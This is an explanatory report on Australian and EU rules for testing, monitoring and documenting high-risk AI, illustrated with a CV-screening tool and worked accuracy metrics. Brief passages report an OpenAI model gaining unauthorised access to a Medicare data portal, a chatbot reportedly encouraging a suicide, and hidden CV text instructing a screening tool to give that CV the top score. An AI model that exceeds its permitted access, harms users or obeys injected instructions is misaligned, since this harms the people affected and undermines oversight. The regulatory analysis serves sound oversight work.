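# Compulsory testing, monitoring and record-keeping for high-risk AI

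## The three duties and where they stand

Laws that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) according to risk place their strictest requirements on high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously affect people's rights, safety or legal position. Software that screens job applicants is a standard example. These laws commonly require an organisation to test a system before releasing it, monitor it once people are using it, and keep records that let an outsider check whether the organisation has complied.

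In September 2024 the Australian government proposed to make testing, monitoring and record-keeping compulsory for high-risk AI, as part of ten legal duties that it called guardrails. The proposal borrowed heavily from the European Union's AI Act, which had entered into force a few weeks earlier. Neither set of high-risk duties applies today. Australia shelved the guardrails in December 2025 and is now planning narrower rules for the developers of the most advanced models. The EU has kept its duties but postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

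Both texts divide the duties between two roles. In the Australian text, a developer is anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications, and a deployer is anyone who supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. One company can be both. The nearest EU term for a developer is "provider", and the EU definition of a deployer is narrower than the Australian one.

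### Why the duties apply before anyone is harmed

Much of the law that already covers AI takes effect after harm has occurred, when someone complains or sues and a regulator or court reviews what happened. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' consultation paper containing the guardrails, sets out the Australian case for acting earlier.

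One argument for the preventive duties is that many organisations can adopt the same flawed system and repeat the same error, while litigation is slow and often costly, and industry practice changes only afterwards. Another is that people may lack proof. A person rejected for a job by an AI system may not know that one was involved, and it may be impossible to trace how it reached its result. Test results and records would give that person, or a regulator, evidence to use. The duties therefore also support the older remedies, which the department meant to keep in force alongside them.

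Many existing Australian laws bind the business that deploys an AI model, although it's the developer who knows what went into the training data and can change the model. A deployer often has neither the knowledge nor the resources to find a fault that arose in training.

Finally, the department appealed to precaution. Regulators of medicines, food and chemicals act under uncertainty when the possible harm is grave enough, and Australia already imposes safety obligations on therapeutic goods before they reach the market. This argument is more pressing for general-purpose models, because no developer can list in advance all the ways people will use or adapt them.

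The department has stronger evidence for some harms than for others. It cites a 2019 study in which a facial recognition system falsely matched African American faces up to 100 times more often than Caucasian ones. Any test that compares groups would reveal such an error, so a developer can find it before release. The department had much less evidence on the gravest possible harms. It conceded that the likelihood and severity of humans losing control of autonomous systems remained unclear because little research had assessed them, so the argument about those harms rests on precaution alone.

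### The ten guardrails, and how three of them interlock

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed that every organisation developing or deploying high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, with clear responsibilities and a strategy for complying with the law;
2. run a risk management process that identifies risks and reduces them;
3. protect the system and control the quality and origin of its data;
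4. test models and systems before release, and monitor the system once it is in use;
5. make sure that humans can oversee the system and intervene;
6. tell people when AI informs decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI generated the content they see;
7. give people a way to challenge a system's use or its results;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain;
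9. keep records that allow third parties to assess compliance;
10. carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the requirements, and certify the result.

Guardrail 4 covers testing and monitoring, and guardrail 9 covers record-keeping. Each is of little use without the other, and guardrail 10 depends on both. A facial recognition system, one of the department's examples, illustrates the connection.

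Before release, the developer measures how accurate the system is for the different social groups who may encounter it. Guardrail 4 requires the developer to judge the result against "specific, objective and measurable performance metrics". Under guardrail 9, the developer then records the methods and results in a file that also describes the datasets, the system's capabilities and limitations, the human oversight arrangements and the steps taken against known risks. The conformity assessment relies on that file and on the accountability process from guardrail 1. If the assessor finds that the system complies, the organisation receives a certificate that it can show to the public, and may put the system on the market.

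Monitoring comes next. Suppose the cameras or the crowds change and accuracy falls, which engineers call drift. The deployer notices and, under guardrail 8, reports a significant failure to the developer. If either organisation retrains the system, or otherwise changes it in a way that significantly affects compliance, that organisation needs a new conformity assessment. It must also repeat the assessment periodically, even if nothing has changed. Without monitoring, an organisation could hold a valid certificate for a system that no longer performs as it did when it was assessed.

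This arrangement has weak points. An assessor who works from a file sees only the tests that were run and recorded, and will notice that one is missing only if they know to look for it. The department also left open whether developers, a third party or a government body would do the assessing, and expected that the short-term answer could depend on how many qualified assessors there were. The list of records includes test results from the development phase but has no separate entry for monitoring data, although organisations would have to keep records over the system's whole lifecycle. A legislator would have had to add such an entry if outsiders were to check the monitoring duty as closely as the testing duty.

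### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The three duties are not binding because they appear only in a consultation paper. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked for views on three legal routes to make them binding. The routes differ mainly in who would enforce the guardrails and whether the guardrails would apply to developers.

Under the domain-specific approach, each department would review its own laws and add the guardrails where they were missing. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, a company that works in a single sector would face little duplication, and the government could learn as it went. But pre-release duties could go only into regimes that already allow for them, such as the one for therapeutic goods. Regulators with other priorities, or without technical staff, might not act. The department expected gaps, inconsistent definitions and a heavier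 burden on companies that work in several sectors. It also accepted that pre-release duties across the whole economy might need further legislation.

The second route was framework legislation, a single new act that would define high-risk AI and the guardrails for everyone. Its provisions would have no effect until Parliament amended another law to refer to them. That law's regulator would then enforce them with its existing penalties. Definitions would be consistent across the economy, but regulators' powers would still differ because each could act only within the scope of its own law, which might not cover developers.

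The third option, a new AI Act, would contain the definitions, the guardrails and the means of enforcing them. An independent AI regulator would oversee it, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The option was modelled on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that lapsed in January 2025. Like that bill, an Australian act could exempt fields whose own rules were already adequate, such as medical device software. The risks were duplicate obligations and confusion between regulators, and equipping the new regulator would take time and money.

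The department did not choose between these options, but its analysis leans towards the third, at least for testing. A model's developer is usually best placed to test it before release, and only a new act would be sure to bind developers in every sector.

### What became of the proposal

The Australian government had been moving towards compulsion since January 2024, when it published an interim response to an earlier consultation. The response reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. It also promised that low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather, could develop unimpeded. A temporary group of experts then advised on what compulsory duties might involve.

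The proposals paper followed in September 2024, with a Voluntary AI Safety Standard that gave organisations practical guidance in line with the guardrails while they waited for legislation. "From today, we're starting to put those protections in place," said the industry minister, Ed Husic, in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*. Only the voluntary standard took effect. Husic lost the portfolio in 2025. Technology companies had objected to the guardrails, and the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, suggested pausing them.

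The National AI Centre, a government body that promotes business use of AI, released its Guidance for AI Adoption on 21 October 2025, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Spread the benefits*. The guidance succeeds the voluntary standard, is also voluntary, and condenses good practice into six items.

On 2 December 2025 the government published the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). The plan's chapter on safety, *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention the guardrails, either to withdraw or to postpone them, and commentators have described their fate in different ways. The chapter commits the government to building on existing law and leaves each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field. If more regulation proves necessary, the government says it "will not hesitate to intervene".

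The new industry minister, Tim Ayres, said more explicitly that the guardrails were on hold and that existing law would do for the short term while the government decided their future (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). But Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the plan a major reversal which confirmed that Australia would not implement the guardrails. The law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* gives clients the same reading and adds that there will be no standalone AI Act. The guardrails are still officially on hold, but a year later this is hard to distinguish from abandonment, since the government's initiatives in 2026 have gone in other directions.

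The plan created an AI Safety Institute, and Johnson reports that the government set aside $29.9 million for it. The institute's task is to monitor and test AI capabilities and to advise ministers and regulators. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources does not describe any power for the institute to make a developer hand over a model or its records.

In July 2026 the government returned to legislation, with a different target. On 15 July it established an Office of AI to "design and legislate" a set of Australian standards for AI, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. Most of what it announced about the standards concerned infrastructure. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* lists legal obligations for large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full connection costs and use water efficiently.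 A bill was expected in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports five consumer safety priorities released on 20 July. The closest to the old guardrails is a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies responsible for building in safety by design and dealing with potential harm in advance. But a general duty of care does not specify which tests a company must run or which records it must keep.

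A consultation in September 2026 added detail to the infrastructure plans. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026) asks for views on requirements for large data centres and on conditions for training AI models in Australia. According to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026), the consultation also touched on the safety of the most advanced models. It was not about high-risk uses such as recruitment or credit.

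Then, on 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced compulsory safety and security rules for frontier AI companies, meaning the developers of the most technologically advanced models. The announcement followed a rapid review that the government had commissioned after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a Medicare data portal. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) counts six duties. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) and White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, they include requirements to:

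- allow independent evaluation of models;
- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- carry out risk assessments;
- disclose the company's safety and security framework on an ongoing basis.

A new regulator would enforce the duties and could seek significant penalties. The rapid review also recommended that the government consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches. Xinhua reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but accepting this one does not commit it to making criminal penalties law.

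This takes the same form as the third route from 2024, a new statute with its own regulator and obligations on developers, but it would apply to a much smaller group. A recruitment firm that screens CVs with AI, or a shop that runs facial recognition, would have no obligations under it unless it also developed frontier models. The requirement for independent evaluation keeps parts of guardrails 4 and 10. Incident reporting would be stricter, because frontier companies would report to the government, whereas the 2024 text had deployers report failures to developers. The duties described in the press do not include a general obligation to keep records for outside assessors, although a company would struggle to pass an independent evaluation without documentation.

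The three duties are not law yet. EconoTimes reported on the day of the announcement that the government had set no date for introducing the frontier legislation, and it is not clear whether the duties will go into the same bill as the data centre standards. For now, an Australian organisation with a high-risk system must obey privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination and sector law, which in a few fields requires checks before release. No Australian statute requires it to test, monitor and document a system simply because it is high-risk AI.

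### The EU AI Act and its dates

The EU did pass a general law, the AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 member states. It bans a few uses, sets duties for high-risk systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities share enforcement. Australian officials drew on the Act for each of the three duties. Guardrail 4 follows its rules on "post-market monitoring", the EU term for a developer's planned collection of data on a system in use, and guardrail 9 follows its rules on records.

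The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The bans began to apply in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. High-risk systems fall into two groups with separate start dates. The first covers uses the Act lists, including recruitment, education, access to credit and law enforcement. The second covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

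The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of a package of amendments that the Commission calls the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, one reason it gave was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late.

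Because of the postponement, nobody has yet observed the EU's high-risk duties in operation, so evidence on how such duties work has to come from older and narrower regimes. The postponement has also left some of the literature out of date. Several papers from 2026 still give 2 August 2026 as the start date for listed uses, and the timetable in the Australian proposals paper is older still.

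## Working out which systems and organisations are covered

Before testing, monitoring or documenting an AI system, an organisation has to work out whether the system is high-risk and which duties the organisation has. In an invented example, a company in Melbourne builds a CV-screening tool and sells it to two employers, one in Sydney and one in Munich. The tool scores each CV against the job description and draws up a shortlist. The Sydney employer receives 2,000 applications a month, and the tool shortlists 500 of them.

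For Sydney the answers are hypothetical. For Munich they will matter once the EU's postponed duties begin to apply in December 2027.

### Six Australian principles

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed that each organisation should judge for itself whether its use of AI is high-risk. It would consider the risk of adverse effects on:

- a person's rights under Australian human rights law and Australia's international obligations;
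- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position, including defamation and effects of similar weight;
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

The sixth principle is the severity and extent of those effects. It largely determines which systems are covered, because almost any software could harm somebody. The organisation would consider who might be harmed, how many people that includes, how serious and likely the harm is, and how well existing safeguards reduce it.

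Australia has no federal charter of rights, so the principle on rights relies on discrimination law and on treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It covers only unjustified interference, so it allows proportionate measures, such as those that protect public safety. The principle on legal effects resembles a rule in the EU's data protection law. The department was thinking of people who can't realistically opt out of a system that affects their access to housing, finance or other essential services.

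The department classified a few systems itself. An automated service that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job is high-risk, because it can deny people access to work and discriminate against certain groups. The Melbourne company's tool is one of these services, and it turns away 18,000 applications a year at the Sydney employer alone. A rostering system could be high-risk if it is likely to ignore things like an employee's caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably isn't high-risk. Facial recognition in a shop may or may not be, depending on what the shop does with the matches.

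If safeguards count towards a system's classification, a company could argue that its own precautions make its system low-risk, and so escape the law that would have let an outsider check them. A statute could avoid this by requiring organisations to assess the risk as it would be without those precautions.

### The EU's list and its exemption

The AI Act leaves less to the organisation's judgement. Article 6 makes a system high-risk by one of two routes. The first covers any AI system that is a product regulated by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Under the July 2026 amendments, which appear in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

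The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, such as credit, insurance and public benefits;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- courts and elections.

Only the uses named within each area are covered. For example, the list includes scoring the creditworthiness of individuals but not of companies. Whether a system is covered depends on its intended purpose, which the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* define as the use the provider specifies in its own information and documentation.

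Annex III lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", so it covers the CV-screening tool. The number of applicants makes no difference, so the tool would still be high-risk if the Munich employer received 20 applications a month.

Article 6(3) then lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must be intended to do at least one of these things:

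- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how they will perform at work.

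The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly and give examples from recruitment. Software can qualify if it schedules interviews, checks a lawyer's bar membership against an official register or organises CVs in a searchable database, but not if it scores, ranks or shortlists applicants.

The Melbourne company's tool remains high-risk because its shortlist influences who gets an interview and because scoring a person's suitability from their CV is a form of profiling. Having a recruiter review the shortlist wouldn't change this, since the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Splitting the tool into harmless-looking modules wouldn't help either, because the Commission would judge their combined purpose. It takes the same view of AI agents that work together.

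A provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. But it must write down its reasons before release, register the system in an EU database and give the written reasons to the authorities on request. An authority can penalise a provider that it finds has misclassified a system to avoid the duties.

The guidelines are still a draft, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding. The section on general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

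### Principles or a list?

The department preferred principles, mainly because they are more flexible, but asked for views on a list. A list can cover trivial uses that fall within a sensitive area, and it can miss uses that nobody had thought of when it was written. The EU added the exemption in Article 6(3) to deal with the first problem. To deal with the second, Article 7 lets the Commission add new uses to the EU's list without passing a new law.

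However, the Commission can use that power only within the eight areas. The department mentions a Belgian man who reportedly took his own life in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him to. An Australian company would have to consider such a risk under the principle on health and safety. In the EU, a companion chatbot falls outside the eight areas unless it also does something like recognising emotions from a user's face or voice. The Commission could not add companion chatbots by itself, even if the evidence of harm were strong.

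The argument for a list is that it gives companies more certainty. Two companies selling the same rostering software could apply the Australian principles honestly and reach opposite conclusions, and both would have a financial reason to decide that the software is low-risk. The guardrails would bind only organisations whose systems are high-risk, so a company that wrongly decided its system was low-risk would have no duty under them to record its reasoning. The EU requires providers to document and register exempted systems, so the authorities at least know which systems to check.

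Applying a list still requires judgement. The Commission's draft guidance on Annex III and the exemption is nearly 150 pages long, and much of it covers borderline cases. For example, a tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has already set the required qualifications, but high-risk if the tool sets them.

For testing and record-keeping, certainty seems to matter more than flexibility, because these duties begin while a system is under development. A company that learns from a court three years later that its system was high-risk can't then document how it chose the training data. A list gives most companies an answer in time, and legislators can use principles to decide what to add to it. Article 7 works this way within its eight areas, requiring the Commission to consider, among other things, how many people a system could harm, how severely, and whether they can opt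 out. The department was open to a similar combination, with listed uses in a statute or in official guidance.

### Why the guardrails would have covered every general-purpose model

Both the principles and the list start from a system's purpose, which is little help when a model can do many things. The department therefore proposed a separate category for general-purpose models. Its definition, adapted from Canada's draft law, covers any model that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems.

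The department wanted the guardrails to apply to all of these models, mainly as a precaution, since it may be too late to prevent a particular harm by the time it becomes foreseeable. Because most of the highly capable models come from abroad, the department also wanted the Australian rules to match those their developers already face.

The paper is inconsistent about which models are covered. An earlier passage limits the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, and one consultation question suggests a threshold based on computing power, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The broad definition would cover a small language model that a university releases for research, as well as the largest commercial models. The university would have to carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or show a dangerous capability) and a conformity assessment.

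The EU places basic duties on all general-purpose models and further duties on those that pose "systemic risk", which depends on how capable the model is and how far its effects could spread. A system built on a general-purpose model is high-risk only if the system's own purpose makes it so. This matches the duties to the risk better than a definition based on adaptability alone, since almost any modern language model is adaptable. The department may have seen this problem, because it asked whether only some of the guardrails should apply to some models. The government's November 2026 plan focuses on frontier AI companies, which is closer to the narrower approach.

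### Who tests, who monitors and who keeps records

Once a system is classed as high-risk, the duties must be divided among the organisations involved. The department's rule of thumb was that a duty should fall on whoever has the information and control to carry it out. An attachment to its paper applies this rule to each guardrail. For the CV-screening tool, the duties would be divided roughly as follows.

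| Duty | Developer (the Melbourne company) | Deployer (the Sydney employer) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests the model before release, using measures that suit its purpose, such as accuracy and fairness | Has no separate duty to test |
| Monitoring | Monitors and improves the tool, using feedback and data from employers where appropriate | Watches the tool in use for new risks, guided by the developer's information, and reports adverse incidents to the developer |
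| Records | Documents the data, training, testing and design decisions | Keeps records of how it deploys and uses the tool |

The empty cell in the testing row could matter because the Melbourne company may have tested its tool on CVs from other industries or cities, and only the Sydney employer sees who applies for its jobs. Guardrail 2 would require the employer to manage the risks of its own use, and a careful employer would try the tool on past applications first. But the attachment does not require that test, and neither would a statute that followed the attachment.

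The Melbourne company would also count as a deployer in Australia, because it supplies the tool to others. For the EU, Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority in a professional capacity, so the Munich employer is the deployer and the Melbourne company is the provider. EU rules cover the company despite its location because it places the tool on the EU market.

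"Provider" has a slightly different scope from the Australian "developer". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider may develop a system itself or have someone else develop it, as long as it puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. The Melbourne company would therefore still be the provider if it had hired a contractor to write the whole tool. Under the Australian definition, the contractor would be a developer, and it is less clear whether the Melbourne company would be one too.

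Two roles are often too few to describe an AI supply chain. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides companies into those that build foundation models, those that fine-tune them, those that integrate them into products and those that deploy the result. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) finds that supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles allow for.

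If the Melbourne company built its tool on another firm's language model, it would be responsible for the finished tool without knowing how that firm had trained the model. Article 25(4) of the Act therefore requires a written agreement between the two, specifying the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. A small company may have little power to negotiate such terms with a large AI developer. The EU's AI Office may publish template terms, but their use is voluntary.

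### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

A deployer can also change roles. Under the current text of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the Munich employer would become a provider in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the tool, for example to offer it to subsidiaries as a house product. A contract can still allocate the obligations differently.
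- It makes a substantial modification, meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the tool's compliance or its intended purpose. Retraining the tool on the employer's own past hires could qualify.
- It takes a system that was not high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose.

The third situation is the easiest to get into by accident. If the Munich employer replaced the tool with a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants, it would be giving the chatbot a purpose listed in Annex III. As Article 25 is worded, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties to test and document it.

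When the role passes to a new provider, the original provider loses it for that system but has to cooperate. Under the July 2026 amendments, this includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing.

None of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore protect itself with a sentence in its terms of use. An employer who ignores that sentence takes on all the duties but has no right under this article to the documents needed to fulfil them. Employers who have read the terms have a strong reason not to use a chatbot in this way.

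The Australian paper mentions the EU rule but does not specify how far a deployer could adapt a model before becoming a developer. Its draft definition counts anyone who adapts or combines AI models as a developer so, read literally, even a minor adjustment would give the Sydney employer all of a developer's duties. An employer that only put its own logo on the tool would not become a developer, because it would not have designed, built, trained, adapted or combined anything. The EU's substantial modification test seems the better starting point, although companies will still argue about which changes are substantial.

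### Openly released models

This division of duties assumes that the developer keeps some control. If a company runs its model on its own servers and customers use it over the internet, the company can observe how the model behaves, correct faults and cut off access. If the company instead publishes the model for download, anyone can alter it, and the company can't recall the copies. It may not know who its deployers are, in which case it will not receive the feedback that the Australian monitoring duty depends on.

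A deployer who downloads the model can test how the finished system performs but can't reconstruct how the original developer selected the training data, so placing all the duties on deployers would not solve the problem. Placing them all on the original developer would make it answerable for changes it never saw, and might discourage it from publishing the model at all. The department asked for suggestions but proposed no rule. It also wanted a definition of open source strict enough to prevent "open-washing", in which companies call a model open to escape regulation.

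In the EU, those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence do not need a written agreement with the providers who build on them. This exception does not cover general-purpose models, so a company that publishes one must still agree terms with anyone who uses it in a high-risk system. That seems impractical for a model that thousands of strangers can download. The licence might serve as the agreement, but it is unclear from Article 25 whether a standard licence would be specific enough.

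## Testing a system before release

Guardrail 4 required the metrics for pre-release testing to be "specific, objective and measurable", but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources left the choice of methods and metrics open because they depend on what the system is for and what could go wrong. It suggested testing for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity or fairness, and added adversarial testing for general-purpose models.

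*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system during development, as appropriate, and always before release. The tests must identify the best measures against the system's risks and show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. Before testing, the provider must define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds". A metric is the quantity to measure, such as the share of qualified applicants a tool rejects, and a threshold is the value at which the system fails the test.

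Guardrail 4 mentions metrics but not thresholds. Its wording would allow a company to find that its tool rejects 15% of qualified applicants and only then decide that 15% is acceptable. The EU rule prevents this, and an Australian statute would have needed a similar rule for the testing duty to have much force.

The texts also differ in what the company has to test. Guardrail 4's heading covers both models and systems, but the text below it requires pre-release testing only of the model. The EU duty applies to the whole system. In the CV-screening tool, a model might produce a score for each applicant while ordinary software compares that score with a cut-off. Testing only the model would not show if the cut-off was too high.

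Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must also achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so the Munich employer would receive them with the tool. Robustness includes coping with errors and inconsistencies, such as a CV in an unusual layout. Cybersecurity includes resisting inputs designed to mislead the model, such as hidden text in a CV that instructs the tool to give that CV the top score. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also prevent its biased outputs from shaping what it learns next. A CV tool would run this risk if it learned from the people it had helped to hire.

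### Choosing what to measure

Testers need a precise statement of the system's intended use. The Melbourne company might state that its tool shortlists applicants for office jobs in Australia and Germany, from CVs in English or German, and that a recruiter then decides whom to interview. From this, the testers can work out which errors matter and whose CVs they need, which they couldn't do from a vague statement such as "helps recruiters work faster". Article 9 also requires the provider to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, which here could include an employer never looking at the rejected applications.

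The metrics come next. Suppose the company collects 3,600 past applications, and experienced recruiters judge 900 of the applicants to be qualified. The tool shortlists 805 of those 900 and 270 of the 2,700 unqualified applicants.

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions as a share of all decisions | 90% |
| Precision | Qualified people as a share of those shortlisted | 75% |
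| Recall | Shortlisted people as a share of those qualified | 89% |

These figures describe the same tool, and the company could truthfully advertise any of them. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that choosing between such metrics is partly a moral decision, because each metric gives different weight to different errors. Their main example is an app that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a skin cancer. Because melanoma is rare, an app that always reported "no melanoma" could be more than 99% accurate. Plain accuracy also gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary visit to a dermatologist.

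In recruitment, the two kinds of error affect different people. The employer bears the cost of interviewing an unqualified applicant, while a qualified applicant who is turned away loses a chance of work. The Melbourne company's customers are employers, so it has a commercial reason to favour precision. Recall is closer to measuring the harm that makes the tool high-risk, because it accounts for wrongly rejected applicants and precision does not.

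Combining metrics can hide this choice. A common combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A tool for screening applicants with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1 score, 0.72, as one with 60% precision and 90% recall, but the first rejects 40% of qualified applicants and the second rejects 10%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the metrics separately, so that outsiders can see which errors the developer decided to tolerate.

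In the AI Act, "accuracy" means how well a system performs the task it was designed for, which is broader than the metric of that name. The European Commission explained this when it requested technical standards for the Act. Providers must list and justify their metrics in the technical documentation, but neither the Act nor existing standards prescribe which metric to use for a given purpose or how to justify the choice.

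### Setting thresholds before seeing the results

The threshold sets how much harm the company will accept. One starting point is how well people do the same job, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the company must still choose between the average person and the best one. The threshold also depends on the system's role. A melanoma detector that replaces check-ups by dermatologists should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be useful at a lower standard.

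The Melbourne company could ask several recruiters to screen the same 3,600 applications and count how many qualified people they reject. The tool should arguably meet a stricter limit than the recruiters, since it would repeat its errors for every employer that bought it.

Suppose the company decides that the tool may reject no more than 12% of qualified applicants overall, and that the rejection rates of any two groups may differ by no more than 5 percentage points. Setting these limits before testing matters because the company could make almost any result look acceptable afterwards. Article 9 does not require a provider to submit its limits to anyone before testing, so an assessor would need a dated test plan to confirm that they were set beforehand.

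The Act doesn't define "probabilistic". The word could mean a limit on how often the system makes an error. It could also mean that the provider must decide how confident it needs to be that the true error rate is within the limit. The second reading is more demanding and, as the calculations below show, more protective.

### What the technical standards add

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected companies to take their measurement methods from technical standards, and named two. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 gives guidelines on testing AI-based systems. ISO/IEC TR 24027 covers bias in AI systems and in decisions made with their help, so it is more relevant to comparisons between groups. Both are technical reports, which provide information and set no requirements, so a company can use their methods but an assessor can't certify that it complies with them.

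Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues credit TR 29119-11 with a rule, missing from guardrail 4, that developers should justify their choice of metrics by the model's risks. For the CV tool, that would mean explaining why recall matters to the people it screens. But the researchers also find that international standards on software testing and machine learning focus on procedure and give little advice on what level of performance is acceptable.

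The European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still being drafted in January 2026. It is meant to cover how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to document. Once the EU had cited it in its Official Journal, companies that followed it would be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that it will settle the difficult choices, because European standards bodies usually avoid moral questions and there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates. Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but the researchers could not find out whether anyone was working on them.

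Uniform thresholds seem unlikely to work across all high-risk uses, since a tolerable error rate for a CV-screening tool could be disastrous for a system that controls a gas network. Rather than leave each company to choose its own threshold, a regulator could set a default limit for a particular use, such as the largest acceptable gap between groups in recruitment, and require any company that departs from it to explain why.

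### Assembling the test data

A test predicts how a system will perform only if the test data resemble the cases the system will handle. The developer also has to keep the test data out of training, because a model may do well on examples it has already seen. If one person applied for three jobs, the Melbourne company should put all three applications in either the training data or the test data. The same applies to developers of melanoma detectors who have several photographs of one patient.

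The usual method of dividing the data is stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or age, the same in each part. Someone has to choose those characteristics, and the more there are, the harder they are to balance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can have the right proportions of women and of Black people but too few Black women to show how the system treats them.

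Testing by group also requires knowing who belongs to which group, but EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers of high-risk systems may use such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias, and this permission accompanies a duty to look for it. The July 2026 amendments extended the permission to deployers in a new Article 4a. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the use must be strictly necessary and that Article 4a does not itself oblige anyone to look for bias. The Munich employer could therefore check how the tool treats different ethnic groups in some circumstances, but Article 4a wouldn't require it to.

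The hardest part may be deciding what counts as a correct answer. The Melbourne company could save money by counting applicants as qualified if employers had previously invited them to interview. But if those employers had overlooked good applicants from one group, the test would mark the tool as correct whenever it overlooked the same applicants. Asking recruiters to reassess the CVs with names removed costs more but avoids some of this bias.

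### The Epic sepsis model

A model for predicting sepsis in hospitals shows how much the definition of a correct answer can matter. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of health record software, released the model in 2018. It gave each patient a sepsis risk score and could alert staff, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

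Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

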